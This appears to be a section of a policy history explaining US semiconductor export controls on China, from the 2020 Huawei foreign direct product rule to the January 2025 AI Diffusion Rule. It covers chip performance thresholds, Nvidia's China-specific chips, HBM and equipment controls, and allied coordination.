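| HiSilicon design, made by TSMC | Usually no licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| MediaTek design, made by TSMC | Usually no licence | Usually no licence | Licence needed |

An industry association asked BIS to exempt chips made with older processes, such as 28 or 65 nanometres, arguing that they mattered less for security. BIS refused, but agreed to review applications case by case when the chips could support only 4G or older telecoms equipment. It kept the presumption of denial for 5G.

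### What happened to Huawei

Huawei had been stockpiling chips and other parts since before its listing. The May 2020 rule gave it one more chance to add to its stocks, because TSMC could still deliver chips it had begun making before May 15 if they shipped by September 14. One company asked BIS to extend the deadline to November, but BIS declined because no other producer had asked. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the rule came in, and Huawei hurried to collect the chips already in production.

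The stockpile kept Huawei's phone business going for a time. Huawei sold more smartphones than any other company in the second quarter of 2020, and that autumn it launched a flagship phone with processors TSMC had made before the deadline. But Huawei could not replace those processors once they ran out. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of Chinese buyers, which allowed Honor to buy chips again. Some of Huawei's 2021 phones used 4G-only Qualcomm processors, which Qualcomm could supply under US licences.

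Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, partly because the chip shortage had led it to sell Honor. HiSilicon could still design leading-edge processors but had nobody to make them. Huawei survived on its networks, its other businesses and its sales in China, and later returned with AI chips made by SMIC. The rule did far more damage in a year than the listing alone had done, because it restricted a foundry that Huawei could not replace.

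### The Dutch EUV licence, 2018–2019

The de minimis test had already limited US authority in another case. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. US officials looked for a way to block the sale, and the Commerce Department audited the machine but found that American parts made up less than 25% of its value, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

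The United States could then only try persuasion. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, US officials gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China got the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on June 30. The Dutch government did not renew it, and ASML never shipped the $150 million machine.

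The timing suggests that the pressure worked, although the account rests largely on unnamed sources and the Dutch government would not discuss the case. The decision has lasted, and AEI, a conservative research institute in Washington, credits the controls with keeping EUV machines out of China altogether. But ASML kept selling the older DUV machines and expected its sales to China to grow in 2020.

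### SMIC's listing, December 2020

SMIC could make chips for the Chinese companies that TSMC had to turn away. On December 18, 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies help to modernise the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and the country's military industry.

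The restriction on SMIC was much narrower than Huawei's. BIS set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, including EUV technology, and case-by-case review for everything else. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) reported that SMIC mostly made older chips at the time and that a Commerce official called the listing a "forward-looking technology redline". The official expected SMIC to need American tools to reach mass production at 10 nanometres. Yicai Global's *SMIC’s Inclusion in US Trade Blacklist to Blight Its 10nm-and-Under Chip Businesses* reported that SMIC said the listing would hurt its work on advanced processes.

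The word "uniquely" weakened SMIC's listing. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* noted that BIS did not specify which items the word covered. Few machines other than EUV scanners serve only the newest processes. A plant can use the same DUV scanner or etching machine for 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips, so a supplier could argue that almost anything fell under case-by-case review. BIS also did not apply the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule to SMIC, which left most foreign-made equipment outside the listing. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines within about a year.

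### From the buyer to the machine

By early 2021, the United States had good evidence that control over equipment could be more powerful than a ban on a customer. Huawei lost its chips only when BIS used the machines in TSMC's plants as the legal basis for its controls, and SMIC could not buy an EUV machine from anyone. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, looked for other places where this approach might work by dividing the chip supply chain into its parts and identifying possible targets (CSET 2021). The United States already restricted sales of particular chip technologies to all Chinese buyers, but it approved most licence applications, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*.

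The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up in 2018, turned the idea into a proposal. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) argued that controls on AI algorithms would probably fail because they were so widely available, while broad controls on ordinary chips would badly damage American companies. It recommended controlling a few kinds of equipment that only the United States and close allies could make. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan would by default deny licenses to sell China EUV machines and immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV machine, which shine the light through a film of water. The controls would also cover EUV light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers, so that China could not buy the parts and build the machines itself.

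The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted to keep the United States two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. This goal was similar to earlier policy, since US licensing officials had long tried to keep China about two generations behind, according to Silicon UK's *US To Squeeze Chip Choke Points To Thwart China Ambitions*. But NSCAI's *Technology Protection* shows that the commission also wanted to slow the growth of China's own chip industry, whereas the ZTE case was meant to punish misconduct.

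A countrywide control on chipmaking machines also covers affiliates that company lists miss. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* later found that Chinese companies were obscuring their identities to get around such lists. Lithography machines are hard to smuggle because they are enormous and need the manufacturer's engineers to install them.

The proposal threatened much of the toolmakers' business, because China took 29% of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018. Many allied governments also had no legal power to impose export controls on their own and left such decisions to Wassenaar or the European Union. The commission urged them to change their laws. When it reported, the allies were withholding only EUV machines from China, according to van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. More than four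 years later, Ball (2025) testified to Congress that immersion machines were perhaps the best example of equipment that allied controls still did not restrict enough.

The commission proposed much lighter rules for AI chips themselves. Sellers of the most powerful chips would have to report their sales to China and certify that the buyer would not use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance.

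## The October 2022 controls on chips for all of China

On October 7, 2022, BIS went much further than the National Security Commission on AI had proposed. It required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any customer in China, with a presumption of denial. The rule applied equally to a Chinese university, a Chinese internet company and an American company with a data centre in Shanghai. Unlike earlier controls, which had mostly depended on who the buyer was, the new ones depended on how powerful the chip was. They aimed to limit the computing power that China as a whole could buy or build.

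In late August BIS had written to Nvidia and AMD, requiring licences for their best AI chips. Nvidia warned that this put about $400 million in quarterly sales at risk (Fortune, 2023), or roughly 7% of its revenue at the time. The letters bound only those two companies, but the October rule covered any chip above a set performance level. A version of the foreign direct product rule extended it to chips made abroad, so a foreign competitor could not simply take over the lost sales.

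### Military uses and the size of the lead

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mainly military reasons for the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argues that China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and logistics, and run autonomous systems for radar and jamming. It also cites the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS cut off civilian buyers too because, under China's military-civil fusion policy, exporters could not reliably tell which goods would end up in military hands.

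American companies had complied with earlier bans on military sales, but resellers inside China still got the chips to the military, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. In CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, written soon after the rule came out, Gregory Allen reports that the National University of Defense Technology kept building supercomputers after BIS listed it in 2015, using banned Intel chips that it bought through shell companies.

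Three weeks before the rule, President Joe Biden's national security adviser made a broader argument. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited that year's controls on Russia as evidence that export controls could impose costs on an adversary as well as prevent harm.

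Under a sliding scale, the government raises its limits as American chips improve. Allen expected the Biden administration to hold the new limits constant instead, so that the gap between American chips and those China could buy would grow. If the best chips double in speed every two years, a buyer held to a fixed limit falls behind by a factor of four after four years and 16 after eight.

The two aims overlap, but a countrywide limit is likely to slow AI companies more than weapons laboratories. Those laboratories need far fewer chips, as do the supercomputer centres listed in 2015. BIS told critics it had used a "scalpel approach", but the rule's breadth fits Sullivan's aim better. Allen thought the rule was meant to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached.

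### What the rule restricted

The first part covered AI chips and the computers that contain them. It applied to Chinese designs as well as American ones, so a Chinese company could no longer have TSMC make a chip above the limits. This mattered because designers such as Biren and Cambricon were, by CSIS's estimate, perhaps only a year behind Nvidia in design quality.

The second part covered goods for supercomputers. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Many chips that were too slow to need a licence as AI chips still needed one if the seller knew they would go into such a system. A large AI training centre could also count as a supercomputer, because about 5,100 A100s, then Nvidia's standard AI chip for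 data centres, reach 100 petaflops at their peak 64-bit speed.

The third part dealt with chipmaking equipment. BIS listed 11 kinds of machine for depositing materials such as cobalt and tungsten, and required a licence to send them anywhere in China. It also set thresholds for the plants themselves:

| Type of chip | Plant counts as advanced if it makes | What the threshold measures |
|---|---|---|
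| Logic | Chips with non-planar transistors, or on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer | The shape of the transistor, or the generation of the process |
| DRAM (working memory) | Chips with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less | Half the spacing between repeated lines on the chip |
| NAND (long-term storage) | Chips with 128 layers or more | The number of layers of memory cells in the stack |

In a non-planar transistor, current flows through a raised structure, usually a thin fin. This shape lets the transistor shut off the current more completely than a flat transistor can. Nearly all logic chips at 16 nanometres and below use non-planar transistors.

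Once a plant crossed a threshold, exporters needed a licence to send it anything under US jurisdiction that would help it make chips. An American supplier could ship an ordinary inspection machine to a Chinese plant that made only 28-nanometre chips, but needed a licence to send the same machine to a plant that made 14-nanometre chips. This avoided the weakness in SMIC's 2020 listing, because the requirement applied even if a machine could also make older chips.

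The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume denial of license applications for Chinese-owned plants but review those for multinational companies' plants case by case (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Samsung and SK hynix both had large memory plants in China, and Allen saw the exception as a way to win South Korea's support. The rule also restricted parts for Chinese companies that wanted to build their own chipmaking machines.

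The fourth part restricted "US persons", which include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as American companies. From October 12 they needed a licence to ship, help ship or service goods for an advanced Chinese plant, even if the goods were outside US jurisdiction. An American engineer in Shanghai could therefore need a licence to repair a Japanese machine at such a plant. BIS based the restriction on its existing power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that advanced chips could contribute to them.

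This limit took effect quickly because chip plants depend on visiting engineers to install, adjust and repair their machines. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. But no allied government had warned its own citizens that supporting an advanced Chinese plant could amount to supporting such weapons, as a commenter pointed out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The bureau then narrowed the limit so that Americans could more easily work for companies based in closely allied countries.

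### How the chip formula worked

A chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. The first was a score for its speed:

score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation ≥ 4,800

The second was a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. This was the total rate at which data could travel in both directions between the chip and other chips, excluding its working memory.

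Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, 624 × 8 = 4,992. Multiplying by the bit length kept companies from lowering the score by quoting a speed for longer numbers. Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for calculations in which half the numbers in a table are zero and the chip can skip them, but BIS told companies to leave those speeds out of the score.

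The A100's connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. BIS added the second condition because data centres link many chips to train and run large models, while games consoles do not. Allen explains that this left China free to buy fast chips for individual computers. It also gave chip companies a way around the rule, since a chip that did not meet both conditions needed no licence as an AI chip.

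### The A800 and H800

A month after the rule came out, Chinese sellers were advertising servers with a new Nvidia chip, the A800. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) describes it as the first reported American chip designed to fit the new limits. The A800 kept the A100's processing speed but reduced the speed of its connections to other chips to 400 gigabytes a second. The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to go faster, and Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to FX Empire's *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*.

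Nvidia could also have made the A100 legal by reducing its speed by about 4%. That would not have worked for its next chip, the H100, which scores about 15,800 and would have had to lose more than two-thirds of its speed. Slower connections made both chips legal. Nvidia introduced the H800, its version of the H100 for China, in 2023. *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* describes restrictions similar to those on the A800.

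| Chip | Speed score | Connections, gigabytes per second | Licence needed as an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No |

The slower connections delayed a buyer's work more when the chips had to exchange data more often. Suppose eight chips in a server train a model together, each on a different batch of text. After each step, they have to combine their corrections to the model. With a common method, each chip sends 1.75 bytes for every byte of corrections, so it sends 17.5 gigabytes for 10 gigabytes of corrections. An A100 can send 300 gigabytes a second in each direction, so this takes at least 0.058 seconds. An A800 can send only 200 gigabytes a second, so it needs at least 0.088 seconds, or 50% longer.

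The calculations between these exchanges take as long on an A800 as on an A100. If an A100 spends 10% of its time waiting for data from other chips, the same job takes 5% longer on an A800. If it spends 30% of its time waiting, the job takes 15% longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by sending data while the chip is still calculating, or by dividing up the model so that the chips exchange less data. A small model that fits on one chip runs equally fast on either.

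ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* cites an analyst at CCS Insight who called the A800 a significant downgrade for data centres with thousands of chips. Those customers had the most to lose, but most could probably make up a loss of 5–15% by buying more chips or waiting a little longer. The supercomputer rule may have been a bigger obstacle, because a seller who knew that 6,000 A800s were going into one compact system would still have needed a licence.

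The H800's connection speed was less than half the H100's, so exchanging the same data between chips took 2.25 times as long. A job that spent 10% of its time on H100s waiting for these exchanges would take 12.5% longer on H800s, and one that spent 30% waiting would take 37.5% longer. But the H800 could do about three times as much arithmetic as the A100, which BIS had just restricted, and Chinese developers later trained leading models on the H800. For about a year, therefore, the formula made large training systems less efficient but did not stop Chinese companies from buying very fast chips.

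### Why the equipment rules needed Japan and the Netherlands

BIS's October rule did not cover most foreign-made chipmaking machines, so Chinese plants could still buy etching machines from Tokyo Electron and immersion DUV machines from ASML and Nikon. Time's *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China* calls the controls "fundamentally unilateral" and argues, based on the Cold War, that allies have to restrict the same goods.

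American officials reached an understanding with the Japanese and Dutch governments in January 2023, though none of the three published its terms. Japan and the Netherlands then restricted exports of chipmaking equipment without naming China as the target. Japan's rules took effect on July 23 and added 23 kinds of equipment to its control list, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. They made this equipment much harder to sell to China than to friendly countries. The Dutch rules took effect on September 1 and required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i, and for some deposition equipment.

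Four gaps remained:

- ASML could still sell older immersion machines, such as the NXT:1980i, without a Dutch licence. Chipmakers can use these to make 7-nanometre chips, though at a higher cost.
- Japan and the Netherlands controlled listed machines. They did not copy the American rule that restricted almost everything going to an advanced plant, so a company could still send that plant unlisted equipment.
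- Neither adopted an equivalent of the US-persons limit. Japanese and Dutch engineers could go on servicing machines that their American colleagues could not touch.
- Chinese plants had more than nine months after the American rule to buy Japanese machines, and almost 11 months to buy Dutch ones.

The allies' delay may have mattered most. When companies asked for more time to prepare for the US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that even six months would have let Chinese customers buy key machines and stockpile parts. The allied timetable gave those customers longer. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML attributed much of the increase to old orders it could finally fill, so not all of it was stockpiling, but those machines will remain useful for decades.

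### The case for acting, and the objections

Supporters of acting in 2022 thought American leverage would shrink if Washington waited. Chinese chip designers were close behind Nvidia, and Chinese plants were already buying far more equipment than they seemed to need. Allen argued that the American lead was small enough that China could eventually have caught up, and that half measures had failed for a decade.

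American companies objected that they would lose revenue, some of which paid for the research that kept them ahead. BIS agreed that trade with China was important but said that this could not outweigh national security. Allen suggested that the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress had just passed with $52.7 billion for the chip industry, might ease the complaints. The act did little to compensate Nvidia, because most of the money was for building factories and Nvidia has none. Nvidia limited its losses mainly by selling the A800 and H800.

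Many commenters also thought BIS should have won over the allies first. They warned that acting alone would alienate those countries and lead foreign manufacturers to "design out" American parts so that their products no longer fell under US rules. BIS replied that the threat was too urgent to wait and that it expected the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt the controls eventually. That was optimistic, because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia, which had invaded Ukraine in 2022, could block any change. In 2023, BIS made a more useful concession by presuming approval for some sales to chip plants when the customer could get an equivalent foreign product that was not subject to US jurisdiction.

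Another commenter questioned the military rationale, arguing that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips that China can make at home. BIS answered that advanced chips are critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design new weapons. This is plausible, but it supports restricting weapons designers more than restricting every AI company in China. To justify the broader restriction, BIS had to rely on its argument that the two groups are impossible to separate.

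The most serious disagreement was over whether the controls would help China supply its own chips. Before October, critics of the letters to Nvidia and AMD had argued that Chinese chip designers lacked customers because Nvidia's products were better, and could not improve without customers. By one estimate, Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China. The critics said that blocking Nvidia would shift its revenue to Chinese rivals, who could use the money to catch up. Allen accepted this reasoning but thought the full October rule dealt with the problem. He expected Chinese designers to gain customers, but they could not use foreign foundries for their best chips, and Chinese foundries could not buy the American machines needed to make them.

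BIS also acknowledged that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gaps and that China might flood the world with older chips. It said it had concentrated on "key gateway items" that China could not make itself. This was a reasonable answer for 2022, but it depended on Chinese toolmakers progressing slowly and on Japan and the Netherlands refusing to sell the machines that American companies could no longer supply.

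## Tighter limits and a worldwide licence system, 2023 to January 2025

By mid-2023 Chinese companies were legally buying H800s that were more than three times as fast as the limit set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because the chips' connections were slow enough to escape the rule. On October 17, 2023, BIS closed this loophole by dropping the connection limit. BIS said it had learned that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. It told one commenter that it was keeping the connection limit, but the new control text doesn't contain one.

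BIS had controlled only chips that met two conditions at once, but it now set several limits and controlled any chip that reached one of them.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The first measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a tidier version of the 2022 speed score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because chip companies count each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip works with several bit lengths, the highest score counts. The scores of all processing units on the chip are added together.

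The second measure is new:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The applicable area covers only logic dies with non-planar transistors, so memory dies do not lower the calculated density. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.0.

| Control code | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chips for China |
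|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

BIS added density to stop companies from selling more, smaller chips that would be just as powerful together. Suppose a designer splits the A100 into three chips, each with a third of its speed and area. Each has a TPP of 1,664, well below 4,800, but its density is still 6.0, so it needs a licence. Splitting the A100 into four would reduce each chip's TPP to 1,248, below every limit, but the buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips.

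CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* describes a "gray zone" for chips that fall below the main limits but could still defeat the purpose of the rule. For chips covered by 3A090.b, exporters to China could avoid applying for a licence by notifying BIS first, which gave officials a chance to object.

BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. This exempted most gaming hardware, but not Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia listed the card among the affected products, alongside the A800 and H800, in a filing with US regulators quoted in Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA’s China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs*. In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

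The rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It would presume approval for exports to the newly covered countries unless the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

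### The H20

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, had to stay below both a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 3.2 to avoid even the notification requirement. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its speed as 296 trillion operations a second, which at 8 bits works out as:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

The 814 square millimetres are the area of the H100's die, which Nvidia reused with much of its computing power disabled. The resulting chip's TPP was 32 points, or 1.3%, below the limit. If it had reached the limit, it would have fallen in the row where the density limit is only 1.6, and exporters would have had to notify BIS.

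The new limits succeeded in restricting arithmetic speed. The H100's TPP is about 15,800, so a buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match its peak speed. This is a severe handicap for training, which depends heavily on arithmetic. The density limit also made Nvidia use about as much expensive silicon for an H20 as for an H100.

But neither formula measured memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its memory. Tom's Hardware lists the H20 at 4.0 terabytes a second with 96 gigabytes of memory, and the H100 at 3.35 terabytes a second with 80 gigabytes. Since BIS no longer limited connection speed, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second.

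Memory bandwidth matters most in inference, because the chip reads the model's parameters for every token. With a model of 70 billion parameters at one byte each, an H100 could give one user at most about 48 tokens a second, and an H20 about 57. The H20's advantage of about 19% is close to the "over 20%" that SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* gives for running language models.

The H20 loses its lead when one chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them but must do separate arithmetic for each. On these figures, the H100 pulls ahead at about 44 simultaneous users. In practice the H20 would keep its lead somewhat longer, because the chip must also read each conversation's stored text, which takes more bandwidth.

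BIS had aimed its formula at training, but fast memory was becoming more valuable. Over two decades, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips had doubled about every year and a half, while memory bandwidth had taken more than three years to double. Memory bandwidth had therefore become a tighter limit than arithmetic speed for more kinds of work, including the inference done in reinforcement learning.

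*The H20 Problem*, a paper from IFP, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, counted over 1.3 million H20s on order from China, worth more than $16 billion. At about $12,300 each, enough H20s to match one H100's arithmetic speed cost around $82,000, perhaps three times the usual price of an H100, so the limits worked much like a heavy tax on training. IFP also argued that large H20 installations probably broke the separate supercomputer rule, which applied even when the individual chips were legal. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, and sales resumed later that year.

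### Memory and machines, December 2024

Chinese AI chip designers relied on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and BIS restricted it on December 2, 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets the limit by another ratio:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second / area of the package or stack in square millimetres

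The controls cover memory that scores above 2. A stack that measures 10 by 11 millimetres and delivers 800 gigabytes a second, for example, scores about 7.3. BIS chose to limit density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let chip designers use more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit.

BIS made an exception for memory scoring below 3.3 when American or allied companies sent it to packaging plants that they or similar companies owned and ran in China. The chip's designer had to buy the memory directly, and the exporter had to track shipments into and out of the plant and report discrepancies it could not resolve.

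The limit applied to HBM sold separately. Once a manufacturer had packaged HBM with a processor, BIS judged the product by its TPP and performance density. A Chinese company could no longer freely buy HBM for its own chips, but it could still buy an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of it. According to IFP, Huawei had stockpiled HBM before the controls took effect.

The rest of the package dealt with chipmaking. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports new controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool, and 140 additions to the Entity List. The additions included Chinese toolmakers such as Naura. BIS also specified that a software key, the code that unlocks a program or renews permission to use it, needed the same licence as the program. Chinese chip designers with older copies of American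 software could therefore lose access when their keys expired.

Two new foreign direct product rules extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made equipment. One covered certain advanced machines bound for China or another arms-embargoed country. The other covered a wider range of equipment for 16 organisations that BIS had marked on the Entity List for their role in advanced chipmaking. Either rule could apply to a machine because of a single chip inside it.

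If a Singaporean company built a wafer-cleaning machine of a covered type for one of the 16 organisations, the machine could need a US licence even if it used no American designs or parts. If it contained even a small control chip, it would need a licence unless the exporter could show that the chip was made without American tools. BIS found these tools so common in chip plants that it told exporters to presume that any chip had been made with at least one.

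BIS largely exempted exporters in a group of countries whose governments could control chipmaking equipment themselves, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption avoided a dispute with these two countries, the most important allies, but it left the largest Japanese and Dutch toolmakers mainly under their own governments' narrower rules.

### TSMC's chips in Huawei's processors

Since 2020 TSMC had needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei. In October 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one in a Huawei processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In November, US officials ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.

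The number of chips exceeded three million, according to IFP. A foundry could legally make chips for an unlisted Chinese company if the chips stayed below the performance limits, and it relied heavily on the customer to say whether they did. A front company therefore only had to misstate what its chip could do or who would receive it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries found this hard to check. Contracts could bar them from examining a customer's design files, and even with the files, they might struggle to work out a chip's performance. A customer could also have one company make the dies and another package them into a more powerful product. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but later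 concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, or one with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* points out, the second part of the presumption matters because slower chips escape the control if they are not for data centres. Any of three routes overcomes the presumption:

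- **A trusted designer.** BIS approved 33 companies at the start, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could qualify temporarily if they gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
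- **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 companies, including ASE and Amkor, packages the chip and makes the same statement.

For products without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

A foundry can estimate the number of transistors on a chip without the design by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. A 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million, so 30 billion transistors take up about 333 square millimetres. Large AI chips are usually bigger than this, while a typical phone processor is around a third of the size.

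This was a sensible fix, because a foundry knows its own process and can measure a die, but cannot easily tell when a customer is a front company. It still let Chinese designers order small advanced chips for phones and cars. BIS also listed 16 more organisations in China and Singapore, including Sophgo. In 2026 it revised the rules for foundries.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued its last major chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a week before Donald Trump's inauguration. The rule required a licence to export 3A090.a chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was located and had its headquarters. Earlier controls had been meant to keep even small numbers of chips from China, and this one was also meant to control where companies could build the largest AI data centres.

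The rule divided the world into three groups, which the press soon called tiers:

| Destination | Treatment of the fastest AI chips |
|---|---|
| Eighteen partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there that promised not to pass on the chips |
| Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | Small orders exempt, with national caps on larger ones |
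| China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries, plus Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

Companies in the first group also had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing to train the most advanced models. Another exception covered private companies in the first two groups that needed the chips for developing or making hardware. For everyone else in the middle group, BIS counted computing power by adding up the TPP of the chips. Dividing by 15,800, the approximate TPP of an H100, shows the size of each limit:

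| Limit in the middle group | Total TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| One country, for 2025–2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 |
| One country whose government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | About 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | About 40,000 |
| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | About 320,000 |

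BIS would presume approval of licences until a country reached its cap and then deny further applications. The cap excluded small orders under the first limit and chips for validated companies, which had to pass a review and accept security conditions for their data centres. By 2027 a single validated company could have had more than six times as much computing power in a country as all ordinary licence holders there combined. The caps therefore worked largely as an incentive for companies to accept the security conditions.

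BIS set the company quotas to lag about a year behind its forecast for the size of the largest training systems. Validated companies from the United States and its 18 partners had no fixed quota, but they could place no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside this group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. The American companies among them also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

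For the first time, BIS also controlled model weights, the parameters that a developer obtains through training. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with one trillion parameters reaches this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The control also covered models trained abroad on controlled American chips. BIS set a presumption of denial for exports outside the partner countries, but companies from the United States and its partners could store their own weights in most other places if they met security requirements.

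BIS exempted models whose weights were published, as well as closed models no more capable than the best published one, since a thief would gain little from stealing them. Customers abroad could still use even the most advanced American models over the internet.

### The case for the rule, and the objections

Officials worried about diversion through third countries because they had credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in places where no licence was needed. A worldwide requirement would let BIS see where large numbers of chips were going. Model weights are harder to recover than chips because a thief can copy them anywhere in moments. The administration also wanted the largest training centres to be in the United States or countries it trusted. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule and asked for a lower limit on purchases without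 a licence.

Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule as a burden on ordinary commerce that would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft, which could have qualified for validated status, later made a similar argument about the middle group, warning that countries unsure of their future supply would look for other suppliers. Chinese companies had few AI chips to export in 2025, so this was mostly a danger for later years, but governments planning data centres for the next decade had good reason to consider it.

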